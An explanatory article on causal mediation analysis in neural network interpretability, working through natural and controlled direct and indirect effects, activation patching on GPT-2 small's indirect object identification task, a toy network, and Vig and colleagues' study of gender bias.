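# Natural direct and indirect effects through the components of a neural network

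## The question, and the parts of a network it concerns

Causal mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference, splits the effect of a cause into the part that runs through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that reaches the outcome by other routes. Epidemiologists and social scientists developed it to study how causes such as medical treatments or hiring practices affect people. Since 2020, researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have used its definitions with a network's components as the mediators.

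GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, assigns a score to every possible next word after the prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". "Mary" scores well above "John", but replacing the second "John" in the prompt with "Mary" reverses the order. The model processes the prompt through 144 attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and many other components. Researchers want to know how much of the change in output passes through one particular head.

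### A drug, a headache and an aspirin

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, introduced the idea to their field with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug treats a disease but gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin. A trial that compares treated with untreated patients measures the total effect, which combines the two. A manufacturer who wants to know whether the drug would still work if it didn't cause headaches needs to measure the two effects separately.

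The original discussion, *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001), gives two ways to keep aspirin out of the comparison. A researcher can give every patient the same fixed dose of aspirin, with and without the drug, or hold each patient's dose at what they would take without the drug. Pearl called the drug's effect controlled in the first case and natural in the second. The natural effect answers the manufacturer's question, because people would still take aspirin for many reasons besides this drug. It also has a counterpart for the route through aspirin. The researcher withholds the drug but gives each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it, so any change in health must come from the aspirin.

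Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated, and for whom the drug works only when aspirin is present. Without aspirin, as in the untreated case, the drug does nothing for this patient, so the natural direct effect is zero. Suppose aspirin alone also does nothing for the disease. Then giving the patient aspirin without the drug has no effect either. The patient recovers under treatment, but neither the direct route nor the route through aspirin accounts for any of the recovery on its own. Both results are correct, because the drug and the aspirin work only jointly, and there is no obvious way to divide a joint effect into shares.

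Another difficulty with patients is that nobody can collect the data. To learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment, a doctor has to treat them, and then they are no longer untreated. Networks don't have this problem. The unit, meaning the individual case that a counterfactual is about, is a prompt or a pair of prompts, and Vig and colleagues pointed out that an experimenter can produce the model's output for the same unit under any intervention. But the awkward patient has exact equivalents inside a network, and rerunning the model does not make their effects any easier to divide. The central question of the subject is which difficulties of mediation analysis disappear once a researcher can compute every run, and which remain.

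### Where the definitions came from

In 1992, the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland gave a counterfactual account of direct and indirect effects. It applied to nonlinear models, where the size of a direct effect can depend on the level at which the mediator is held. Structural equation modelling, the established method at the time, handled only linear models, where that level makes no difference. In 2001, Pearl combined the idea with causal graphs and extended it from a single mediator to any chosen set of paths. A year earlier, he had dismissed the indirect effect as lacking operational meaning, because no variable could be held fixed to block the direct path. He resolved this by defining the effect in terms of the value the mediator would have taken.

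Vig and colleagues (2020) brought mediation analysis to language models, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators and gender bias as the behaviour to explain. They changed "nurse" to "man" in "The nurse said that" and measured the probability of "he" relative to "she". Others had already forced single neurons on or off in image generators, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, but the 2020 paper made causal scores for components popular. The published version of that survey (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) classifies all of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, by the kind of component each study treats as the mediator.

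### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and only a few of its parts matter for mediation.

The model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often whole words. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook for the TransformerLens software library, lists 15 tokens for the prompt about John and Mary: a marker for the start of the text, then "When", "John", "and" and so on, with the comma as a separate token. The version with the second name changed also has 15 tokens, and all the others stay in the same place. This is deliberate, because it lets an experimenter match each position in one prompt with the same position in the other.

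In GPT-2 small, each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and the vectors pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention part, made up of 12 heads, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and to each earlier one, combines information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the vector at the original position. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the vector has dimensions (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The activation of a head or a neuron is its output on a given prompt, which is a vector at each position for a head and a single number at each position for a neuron.

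Elhage and colleagues call the vector that travels up through the layers at each position the residual stream. Its arithmetic is simple. If x is the stream when it arrives at an attention layer, and h1(x) to h12(x) are the outputs of the twelve heads, then the stream leaves that layer as

x + h1(x) + h2(x) + … + h12(x).

The MLP then adds its own output in the same way, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

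Each layer adds to the stream and never replaces it, so every component has a way around it. For a head in the tenth layer, the original token vectors, the outputs of the nine layers below and the outputs of the eleven other heads in the same layer all reach the later layers without going through that head. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that this holds for every mediator in a transformer by construction. Researchers need a trial to find out whether a drug has any effect apart from the aspirin, whereas a transformer always has this second route, the bypass. On a particular pair of prompts, the bypass may carry nothing of interest.

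The stream is a linear sum, but later components apply nonlinear functions to it. Each layer first rescales the stream by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Attention weights across positions sum to one, so more weight on one name means less on another. MLP neurons apply a nonlinear activation function to their inputs. As a result, the same contribution from one head can have a large effect or almost none, depending on what the rest of the network has added to the stream. Like the drug and the aspirin in the patient example, two contributions may have an effect only when both are present.

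### One task and one number

The example with John and Mary belongs to a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built the task from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Each sentence names two people and then repeats one name as the giver, and the correct next token is the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 small scored the correct name higher than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, and this circuit (the part of a network responsible for a behaviour) has been a standard test case since.

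Measuring an effect requires a single output number. For IOI, this is usually the logit difference, the logit of one name minus the logit of the other. The TransformerLens notebook gives this difference for both versions of the prompt, here always calculated as the logit of "Mary" minus that of the other name.

| Input | Prompt | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Changed input, x1 ("clean") | When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to | +3.337 |
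| Baseline input, x0 ("corrupted") | When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to | −3.202 |

A difference of 3.337 means that the model assigns "Mary" about 28 times the probability of "John". The total effect of the change from x0 to x1 is 3.337 − (−3.202) = 6.539, which a mediation analysis has to divide between a head and its bypass. Circuit studies usually call the two prompts "clean" and "corrupted", though the corrupted prompt in this pair is a normal sentence with a different right answer.

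The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" isolates the model's choice between the two names, whereas the probability of "Mary" also depends on whether the model expects a name at all. An article or a pronoun would also be grammatical, and on a closely related prompt TransformerLens reports 70% for "Mary" and under 5% each for "the", "John" and "them". The model also has a slight built-in bias towards "John", but this adds the same constant to the logit difference in both runs, so it cancels when one run's logit difference is subtracted from the other's. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference because probability can miss components that push against the right answer, and the IOI circuit contains some.

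The researcher also chooses the baseline. Wang and colleagues mostly replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name is repeated and the prompt has no right answer. Swapping only the repeated name, as in the table, keeps the task valid but reverses the answer. The two baselines change the input in different ways, so a head's share of the effect may differ between them.

### Activation patching

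The experiment that puts a component in the role of the aspirin is activation patching. Older papers also call it causal tracing or interchange intervention. Zhang and Nanda describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on x1 and record the activations of its components.
2. Run the model on x0 and note the output.
3. Run the model on x0 again, but when the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the one recorded on x1. Let everything after that point compute as usual, and note the new output.

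The third run corresponds to the patient who gets no drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. If the output moves from −3.202 towards +3.337, the component can carry some of the difference between the prompts. Researchers commonly divide the movement by the total effect, here 6.539, so that 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery of the clean output. A patched run in which the two names tied would score 3.202/6.539, or 0.49. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1, which is one reason not to read them as shares of the total effect.

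The notebook starts with coarse patches, each of which replaces the whole residual stream at one position and one layer. In the early layers, patching at the second mention of a name recovers nearly all of the clean output. Before the first layer, this patch must recover the clean output because the two prompts differ only in that token. Around layers 7 and 8, the information moves to the last position, and patching works there in later layers. These patches locate the information but don't identify the components that moved it. To find those components, the experimenter patches heads one at a time, which takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts to cover every head in GPT-2 small.

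Researchers still routinely use this procedure, with variations. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), the researchers scrambled a list of antonym pairs in the prompt, inserted a head's average activation from intact lists, and recorded how much the probability of the correct antonym rose. The experiments in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) overwrite chosen heads at chosen positions and let all other components run normally. One control uses activations from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens, and another patches randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. An effect counts only if it is larger than the effects in both controls, which guards against crediting a head with an effect that almost any patch would have produced.

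One can also patch in the opposite direction, running the model on x1 and inserting the activation recorded on x0, to see how much of the clean behaviour the patch destroys. Interpretability researchers call this noising, and they call the three-run version above denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching*, warn that the two are not symmetric, because denoising tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the component is necessary for it. Both experiments use the same component and the same two activations, but in denoising the bypass carries the sentence in which Mary gives the bag, and in noising it carries the one in which John does. If later layers only added their inputs, both experiments would return the same number for every head.

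## The definitions, worked through on four runs

With two inputs, x0 and x1, and one mediator, only four runs are possible, because the mediator and the paths that bypass it can each take their values from either input. Y(x, m) is the output when the network runs on input x with the mediator set to m, and M(x) is the mediator's own activation on input x. For example, Y(x1, M(x0)) is the output when the network runs on x1 but the mediator keeps its activation from x0. The total effect and each of the natural effects are differences between two of these four outputs.

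A toy network makes the definitions easy to check by hand. Its input x is either 0 or 1. The bypass carries d = x, the mediator carries m = x, and the output is

Y = 2d + 3m + 4dm.

The bypass alone adds 2 to the output and the mediator alone adds 3. A further 4 is added only when both are on, and this term stands in for the nonlinear later layers of a real network. With x0 = 0 and x1 = 1, the four runs give the following results.

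| Run | Bypass d | Mediator m | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(x0, M(x0)) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y(x1, M(x0)) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y(x0, M(x1)) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Y(x1, M(x1)) | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Y(x0, M(x0)) and Y(x1, M(x1)) are ordinary, unpatched runs. For the pair of prompts about John and Mary, their values are −3.202 and +3.337, as in the earlier table. The two mixed runs are cross-world counterfactuals, which combine the bypass from one input with the mediator from the other. Neither input produces these runs by itself, so the experimenter has to create them by patching.

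The total effect is Y(x1, M(x1)) − Y(x0, M(x0)), here 9 − 0 = 9. The other definitions differ in how much of this 9 counts as the mediator's effect.

### Fixing the mediator

The controlled direct effect answers the question "what would the change of input do if we fixed M?" The experimenter picks a value m, holds the mediator there in both runs, and takes the difference:

controlled direct effect at m = Y(x1, m) − Y(x0, m).

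In the toy network this is (2 + 3m + 4m) − 3m, or 2 + 4m. It equals 2 when the mediator is 0, 4 when it is 0.5 and 6 when it is 1. Without the 4dm term it would be 2 for every value of the mediator.

Pearl calls this the prescriptive reading of a direct effect, because somebody prescribes the level. It suits a doctor who must decide whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment and wants to know how well the drug works in each case. More generally, a direct effect can be worth isolating because it is more stable than the total effect. Pearl borrows Germund Hesslow's example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, so the pill indirectly lowers that risk by preventing pregnancies. This benefit varies with marital status and anything else that affects a woman's chance of becoming pregnant. The pill's direct effect on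 the blood doesn't vary in this way, so a finding about it carries over from one population to another.

There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables fixed cannot block the direct link. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect is not a reliable way to measure the indirect effect. In the toy network the remainder is 7 − 4m, which depends on the level m that the experimenter chose. The remainder can also be nonzero when there is no indirect effect. If the mediator stayed at 0 whatever the input, the total effect would be 2, but the controlled direct effect at m = 1 would still be 6. The subtraction would then give an indirect effect of −4 through a component that the input cannot influence.

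### Letting the mediator keep its own value

Natural effects replace the chosen level with a value that the mediator would have had anyway. The question becomes "what if M stayed as it would have been?", and it has a version for each route:

- pure direct effect = Y(x1, M(x0)) − Y(x0, M(x0)) = 2 − 0 = 2
- pure indirect effect = Y(x0, M(x1)) − Y(x0, M(x0)) = 3 − 0 = 3

Pearl calls them the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect. His legal example shows why they can be useful. In a 1996 discrimination case, a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and everything else had been the same. Keeping everything else the same means keeping this particular employee's qualifications, and using a standard set chosen by a researcher would answer a different question.

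If men are the baseline and the change is from men to women, the natural direct effect is how much men's hiring would change if employers treated their applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is how much men's hiring would change if men had women's qualifications but employers still treated them as men.

Pearl calls this reading descriptive but points out that it also bears on policy. If the law forbids employers to ask about gender, and nothing else in the application reveals it, any remaining effect of gender on hiring has to run through qualifications. A firm that conceals a decision from a competitor wants to know what the decision will achieve without the competitor's reaction, which is a direct effect. A firm that bluffs its competitor into believing in a decision it never took wants the indirect effect. Each of these policies disables one route and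 leaves the other working, rather than fixing a variable at a value. Denoising closely resembles the bluff, since the later layers receive the mediator's x1 activation although the input is still x0.

For a single unit, the natural direct effect is the controlled direct effect with the mediator held at its baseline value. In the toy network that is 2 + 4 × 0 = 2. Across a population, the baseline value may differ from unit to unit. Pearl shows that in simple models without confounding, the average natural direct effect is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how often each level of the mediator occurs under the baseline. If the mediator were 1 on the baseline input for a quarter of units and 0 for the rest, the average would be ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3.

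### Pure and total effects

The terms "pure" and "total" predate Pearl's "natural" and come from Robins and Greenland's *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992). At the time, most researchers estimated direct effects by statistically adjusting for the intermediate variable, and Robins and Greenland showed that this can give biased results. They also showed that randomising the exposure isn't enough to separate direct and indirect effects, even in a crossover trial, where each patient spends time both on and off the treatment. (Networks are in a different position, as discussed later.) Robins and Greenland use two terms for each route, where Pearl uses one.

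A pure effect measures one route while the other stays at its baseline. A total effect measures the same route while the other already carries the changed input:

- total indirect effect = Y(x1, M(x1)) − Y(x1, M(x0)) = 9 − 2 = 7
- total direct effect = Y(x1, M(x1)) − Y(x0, M(x1)) = 9 − 3 = 6

The mediator makes the same move, from 0 to 1, in the pure and the total indirect effect. The move is worth 3 when the bypass carries 0 and 7 when the bypass carries 1. The difference between them is the interaction term:

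interaction = total indirect − pure indirect = 7 − 3 = 4.

Written out in the four runs, this is

Y(x1, M(x1)) − Y(x1, M(x0)) − Y(x0, M(x1)) + Y(x0, M(x0)) = 9 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 4.

The formula is symmetric in the bypass and the mediator, so the total direct effect minus the pure direct effect is also 4. One could equally say that the mediator changes the effect of the bypass or that the bypass changes the effect of the mediator.

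### Which effects add up

There are two ways to get from the baseline output of 0 to the changed output of 9 by switching one route at a time. If the bypass switches first, the output rises by 2 and then, when the mediator follows, by 7. If the mediator switches first, the output rises by 3 and then by 6. Both ways give an exact sum:

- total effect = pure direct + total indirect = 2 + 7 = 9
- total effect = total direct + pure indirect = 6 + 3 = 9

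These sums hold for any network, however nonlinear, and any pair of prompts, because the run in the middle cancels out. Each sum assigns the joint 4 to the route that switches last. Adding the two pure effects gives 5, which leaves out the joint 4, and adding the two total effects gives 13, which counts it twice. Averaging the two orders gives 4 for the direct route and 5 for the indirect one, but like the other two, this is a convention for sharing the joint part, not a discovery about the network.

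The way the routes combine determines how far the sum of the pure effects is above or below the total effect. The table compares the toy network with three simpler cases. The four outputs are in the same order as before: baseline, bypass only, mediator only, both.

| How the routes combine | Four outputs | Pure direct | Pure indirect | Interaction | Total indirect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
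| They add | 0, 2, 3, 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| They reinforce each other (toy network) | 0, 2, 3, 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Both are needed | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The patient who recovers only with both the drug and the aspirin belongs in the row where both are needed. Both pure effects are zero for this patient, but the total indirect effect, which is the effect through the aspirin, includes the entire recovery.

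When either route alone is enough to produce the outcome, the pure effects add up to 2 but the total effect is 1, so the interaction is negative. The total indirect effect is 0 because switching the mediator changes nothing when the bypass already produces the outcome. An analyst who measured only total indirect effects would therefore miss this mediator, just as measuring only pure indirect effects would miss the aspirin.

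Pearl had no separate name for the total effects, so his exact sums look different. He reaches them by running the comparison backwards. For the change from x1 to x0, the natural indirect effect starts from the run on x1 and gives the mediator its x0 value, which takes the output from 9 to 2, an effect of −7. Pearl's theorem subtracts this reversed effect:

total effect = natural direct effect (x0 to x1) − natural indirect effect (x1 to x0) = 2 − (−7) = 9.

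The theorem also has a version with the roles of the direct and indirect effects exchanged. The natural direct effect of the backward change is −6, since it takes the output from 9 to 3. Subtracting this from the natural indirect effect of 3 gives the total effect, 3 − (−6) = 9. Pearl remarks that these relationships look strange. They are the sums from Robins and Greenland's terms in another notation, because each reversed effect is a total direct or total indirect effect with its sign changed. In a linear model, undoing a change has the opposite effect to making it, so the minus signs cancel and the total effect is the familiar sum of the natural direct and natural indirect effects. Without the 4dm term, the toy network is linear and its total effect is 2 + 3 = 5.

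### Splitting the total into three or four parts

Instead of assigning the joint part to one of the routes, one can list it separately. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele published this three-way decomposition in 2013, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply it to attention heads and MLPs:

total effect = pure direct + pure indirect + interaction = 2 + 3 + 4 = 9.

In 2014, VanderWeele divided the total effect into four parts by bringing back the controlled direct effect and, with it, a fixed reference level for the mediator, written m*. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas for a single individual, which is the version that applies to a pair of prompts. With m* = 0.5, the toy network needs two more runs, Y(x1, 0.5) = 5.5 and Y(x0, 0.5) = 1.5. The parts are:

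- controlled direct effect: Y(x1, m*) − Y(x0, m*) = 5.5 − 1.5 = 4
- reference interaction: the pure direct effect minus the controlled direct effect = 2 − 4 = −2
- mediated interaction: the interaction term from before = 4
- pure indirect effect: 3

Their sum is 4 − 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

*Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* gives the usual interpretation in a table: the controlled direct effect is due to neither mediation nor interaction, the reference interaction to interaction only, the mediated interaction to both, and the pure indirect effect to mediation only.

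*The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* gives these parts a medical meaning. Smoking widens the venules (small veins) and may also cause strokes in other ways. The pure indirect effect covers widening that would lead to strokes even in someone who didn't smoke. The mediated interaction covers widening that smoking has caused and that does harm only while smoking is also present. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, concede that mediated interaction is less intuitive than pure mediation and easy to confuse with it. In the toy network, the mediator adds 3 whether or not the bypass is on, and another 4 only if it is on.

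The four parts add up in pairs to two effects already defined. The controlled direct effect and the reference interaction sum to the pure direct effect, 4 − 2 = 2. The mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect sum to the total indirect effect, 4 + 3 = 7. The choice of reference level therefore affects only the parts in the first pair, as a comparison of three levels confirms.

| Reference level m* | Controlled direct | Reference interaction | Mediated interaction | Pure indirect | Sum |
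|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | −4 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

The label "interaction only" is a little misleading for the reference interaction. The two routes only ever reinforce each other in this network, although a value of −2 might suggest that they interfere. The value is negative because the bypass has a larger effect at the reference level of 0.5 than at the mediator's baseline value of 0. When m* equals the baseline value, the reference interaction is zero and we are back to the three-way decomposition. The fourth part is useful only if the reference level means something in its own right, such as a recommended dose of aspirin. For a neuron, the obvious candidates are zero or an average activation, but whether either is meaningful is disputed.

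### What noising and denoising measure

Noising patches the x0 activation into the x1 run. This lowers the toy network's output from 9 to 2, so noising measures the total indirect effect, 7. Denoising patches the x1 activation into the x0 run. This raises the output from 0 to 3, so denoising measures the pure indirect effect, 3. Vaidyanathan and colleagues state that, for any component, noising measures the pure indirect effect plus the interaction.

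Circuit studies commonly divide these by the total effect, which gives 7/9 and 3/9. Noising the mediator destroys 78% of the effect, and denoising it restores 33%. Both percentages are correct. Switching the bypass alone produces 2/9 of the effect, or 22%, so the 67% that denoising the mediator doesn't restore can't all be attributed to the bypass.

Comparing each patched run with the other unpatched run gives the direct effects. The pure direct effect is the noised output minus the baseline output, 2 − 0 = 2. The total direct effect is the clean output minus the denoised output, 9 − 3 = 6. Noising and denoising together therefore give every natural effect and the interaction, with no further runs. The two unpatched runs are the same for every component, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes 288 patched runs and 2 unpatched runs per pair of prompts.

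The distinction disappears if the mediator is so large that nothing bypasses it. Vig and colleagues note that when they intervene on all neurons at once, the indirect effect equals the total effect by definition and the direct effect is zero. Noising and denoising then each turn one complete run into the other.

For any smaller component, the researcher's choice of baseline prompt determines which experiment measures the pure effect. If we exchange the labels, so that the old x1 becomes the baseline, the new pure indirect effect is Y(x1, M(x0)) − Y(x1, M(x1)) in the old labels, or 2 − 9 = −7. This is the old total indirect effect with its sign changed. The new total indirect effect is 0 − 3 = −3, which is the old pure indirect effect with its sign changed. The interaction is −3 − (−7) = 4, the same as before.

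The network doesn't determine which prompt is the baseline. A sentence in which Mary gives the bag works as well as one in which John does, although a prompt with no right answer seems a natural choice.

Averaging over a data set can therefore make a network's routes appear to simply add, even when they interact in every pair of prompts. Suppose the data set contains every pair in both orders, and the score is always the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong name for whichever prompt is x1. Swapping the prompts then also flips the sign of the score. If noising gives 7 and denoising gives 3 in one order, noising gives 3 and denoising gives 7 in the other. Both experiments average 5, and the interaction, which is 4 in one order and −4 in the other, averages 0.

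### One name for two effects

Researchers who write "natural indirect effect" may mean either the pure or the total indirect effect, and they also measure effects on different scales.

Vig and colleagues follow Pearl, so their natural indirect effect is the pure one. They divide each effect by the baseline output because the raw outputs vary greatly between prompts. In the nurse example, the ratio of "he" to "she" rises from about 0.14 to about 13.1 when "man" replaces "nurse", so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Since their direct effect is also pure, the two parts need not add up to the total. According to Vig and colleagues, they do so only when the interaction is zero, meaning that patching the mediator changes the output by the same amount whichever input the rest of the network receives.

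In *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) considered this a shortcoming for studying nonlinear models and changed the definition. They tested whether language models distinguish "Mia and Lin laughed", which implies that Mia laughed, from "Mia and Lin pushed a rock", which may describe something the two did only together. Their output is the odds that a model rejects the inference from the pair to one person, and they measure effects as logarithms of odds ratios. Their natural indirect effect compares the full change of input with a run in which the input changes but the mediator keeps its original value, which makes it the total indirect effect. This effect and the pure direct effect always add up to the total effect.

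The two effects add up to the total because one is a total effect and the other a pure one. This holds for plain differences, such as 7 and 2, as well as for log odds ratios. Ban and colleagues present this additivity as a property of the log odds ratio, citing a proof by VanderWeele and Stijn Vansteelandt, but the logarithm only turns ratios into differences. Two pure effects measured in log odds would still not add up to the total if there were an interaction on that scale.

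Whether there is an interaction depends on the scale. Suppose four runs give odds of 1, 2, 3 and 6. In odds, the interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. In log odds, it is zero, because the bypass doubles the odds, the mediator triples them, and the two together multiply them by six. A logit difference between two names is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so researchers who use the logit difference and researchers who use the ratio can reach different conclusions about interaction even if neither group has made a mistake.

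Vaidyanathan and colleagues also use "natural indirect effect" for the total indirect effect. They explain that they follow VanderWeele, who kept Robins and Greenland's term "pure indirect effect" for the quantity Pearl had called natural. They add that noising is the more common experiment. The table gives each usage with its value in the toy network.

| Source | What "natural indirect effect" refers to | Value in the toy network |
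|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Pure indirect effect, Y(x0, M(x1)) − Y(x0, M(x0)) | 3 |
| Vig and colleagues | Pure indirect effect, divided by the baseline output | 3 before the division, which is impossible here because the baseline output is 0 |
| VanderWeele | Total indirect effect, Y(x1, M(x1)) − Y(x1, M(x0)) | 7 |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Total indirect effect | 7 |
| Ban and colleagues | Total indirect effect, as a difference in log odds | 7, if Y is a log odds |

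## The view that a component's role is its natural indirect effect

Many researchers treat a component's natural indirect effect as the measure of what the component does, whichever of the two effects they mean by the name. On this view, a head has a large role in the behaviour if switching that head alone to its activation from the other prompt changes the output a lot, and no role if the output stays the same.

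### Why the measure is attractive

Before 2020, researchers often studied language models with probing classifiers, small models that learn to predict a property such as grammatical gender from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it. Other researchers tested models on carefully constructed sentences, which shows how a model behaves but not which components produce the behaviour. Vig and colleagues proposed the indirect effect because it links a particular component to a particular behaviour.

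The natural indirect effect also avoids the need to decide what "off" means when testing a neuron by switching it off. Setting the neuron to zero may give it a value that it never takes. The natural indirect effect instead uses an activation that the network produced on another prompt.

The choice of prompts determines what the test measures. Mueller and colleagues give the example of subject–verb agreement, where "The key" takes "is" and "The keys" takes "are". The two prompts differ only in grammatical number, so patching a component between them has an effect only if the component responds to number. Setting a neuron that detects the word "dog" to zero might make "is" less likely after "The dog", but we would learn nothing general about agreement from this. If the neuron responds equally to "dog" and "dogs", patching between "The dog" and "The dogs" leaves its activation unchanged, so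 its indirect effect is zero.

A component that the model needs for agreement also scores zero if it has the same activation on both prompts. Mueller and colleagues accept such omissions and describe these contrasts as precise but low in recall.

Finally, the experimenter knows the total effect and can compare each component's effect with it. They also don't have to guess in advance how the model works, because they can patch every neuron or head in turn and see which ones matter.

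### The nurse and the man

In the founding study of gender bias by Vig and colleagues, changing "nurse" to "man" raises the probability of "he" from 3.1% to 31.5% and lowers that of "she" from 22.4% to 2.4%. These changes produce the total effect of 92.6 calculated earlier, which is measured in multiples of the baseline ratio.

Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts of this kind, the Professions data set. They replaced each profession with the word for the gender that goes against its stereotype, so "nurse" became "man" and "doctor" became "woman". The mediators were neurons at the profession's position. "Neuron" here means one entry of the initial word vector or of a layer's output vector, not a unit inside an MLP.

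To study attention, they used two existing collections of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, Winobias and Winogender. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and measured the ratio of the second continuation's probability to the first's.

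The mediators in this experiment were attention weights, the proportions in which a head draws on the earlier words, rather than the head's output vector. The distinction matters less than it might, because the two prompts differ only in the last word and GPT-2 computes each word's vector only from that word and the ones before it. The vectors for "nurse" and "farmer" are therefore the same in both prompts. Patching the weights changes how much the head draws from each of these vectors at the pronoun, but leaves the pronoun's own vector unchanged.

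The table gives the average total effects for five sizes of GPT-2 and the sum of the indirect effects that Vig and colleagues found when they patched neurons separately.

| Model | Parameters | Total effect, Winobias | Total effect, Professions | Sum of separate neuron effects, Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distil | 82 million | 0.12 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 0.25 | 112.3 | 4.0 |
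| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 0.77 | 116.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 0.75 | 96.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2 xl | 1,558 million | 1.05 | 225.2 | 2.9 |

A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights had total effects of only 0.07 on Winobias and 0.12 on Professions, so the bias comes from training. On Winobias, the bias mostly grows with model size. The Professions averages combine very unequal effects. In GPT-2 small, the effect is 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones.

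### Ten heads and four per cent of the neurons

In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers have much larger indirect effects on Winobias than the rest. Vig and colleagues then patched heads in groups, at each step adding the head that most increased the joint effect. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of patching all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. On an example sentence, one of the three strongest heads attends to the stereotypical candidate for the pronoun, another to the words just after that candidate, and the third to the other candidate.

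Many of the remaining 134 heads reduce the effect, so the ten heads match a net result in which some contributions cancel.

The separate effects of the attention heads nearly add up to their joint effect. Across the GPT-2 models, the gap is between 0.7% and 11.3% of the joint effect. In GPT-2 small, however, the separate effects of the neurons sum to 4.0, while patching all the neurons together has an effect of 112.3.

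Patching all the neurons at once always gives the total effect, so the second of those numbers is not a finding about neurons. The later words receive information about the profession only through the vectors at its position, so once those vectors come from "man", the rest of the network computes what it would have computed if the prompt had contained "man" instead of "nurse".

This also makes it less striking that, in the same study, about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small match the effect of all of them. The model has 13 vectors of 768 numbers at each position, one from the initial word vector and one from each of the 12 layers. Patching the initial vector alone is the same as changing the word, so the 7.7% of neurons in that vector would carry the entire effect in any network of this shape, even an untrained one. Vig and colleagues needed only about half as many, but 57% of those came from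 the initial vector and the first layer.

Vig and colleagues conclude that heads work mostly independently, whereas neurons work in synergy. It is hard to be confident about that contrast because the two experiments cover such different ranges. The joint effect of the neurons is around a hundred times the baseline or more, while the total effect in the head experiment on Winobias is at most about one. Almost any smooth function is close to linear over a small enough change, so small effects tend to be additive whatever lies between the component and the output. When large effects are measured as ratios, however, routes that multiply the odds will look synergistic.

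### Does the total split into direct and indirect?

Vig and colleagues used pure direct and pure indirect effects, which need not add up to the total effect. On Winobias, their sum was close to the total, both for each of the ten strongest heads in GPT-2 small and for all heads together. Vig and colleagues called this surprising for such a nonlinear model.

This isn't very surprising for a single head, because the bypass carries most of the effect. The sum will therefore be close to the total even if the interaction is as large as the head's own contribution. The result for all heads together is better evidence, because their indirect effect is large and exceeds the direct effect in every model except the smallest. The remaining direct effect may come from the pronoun itself, since "he" could make "was caring" less likely whatever professions the sentence mentions.

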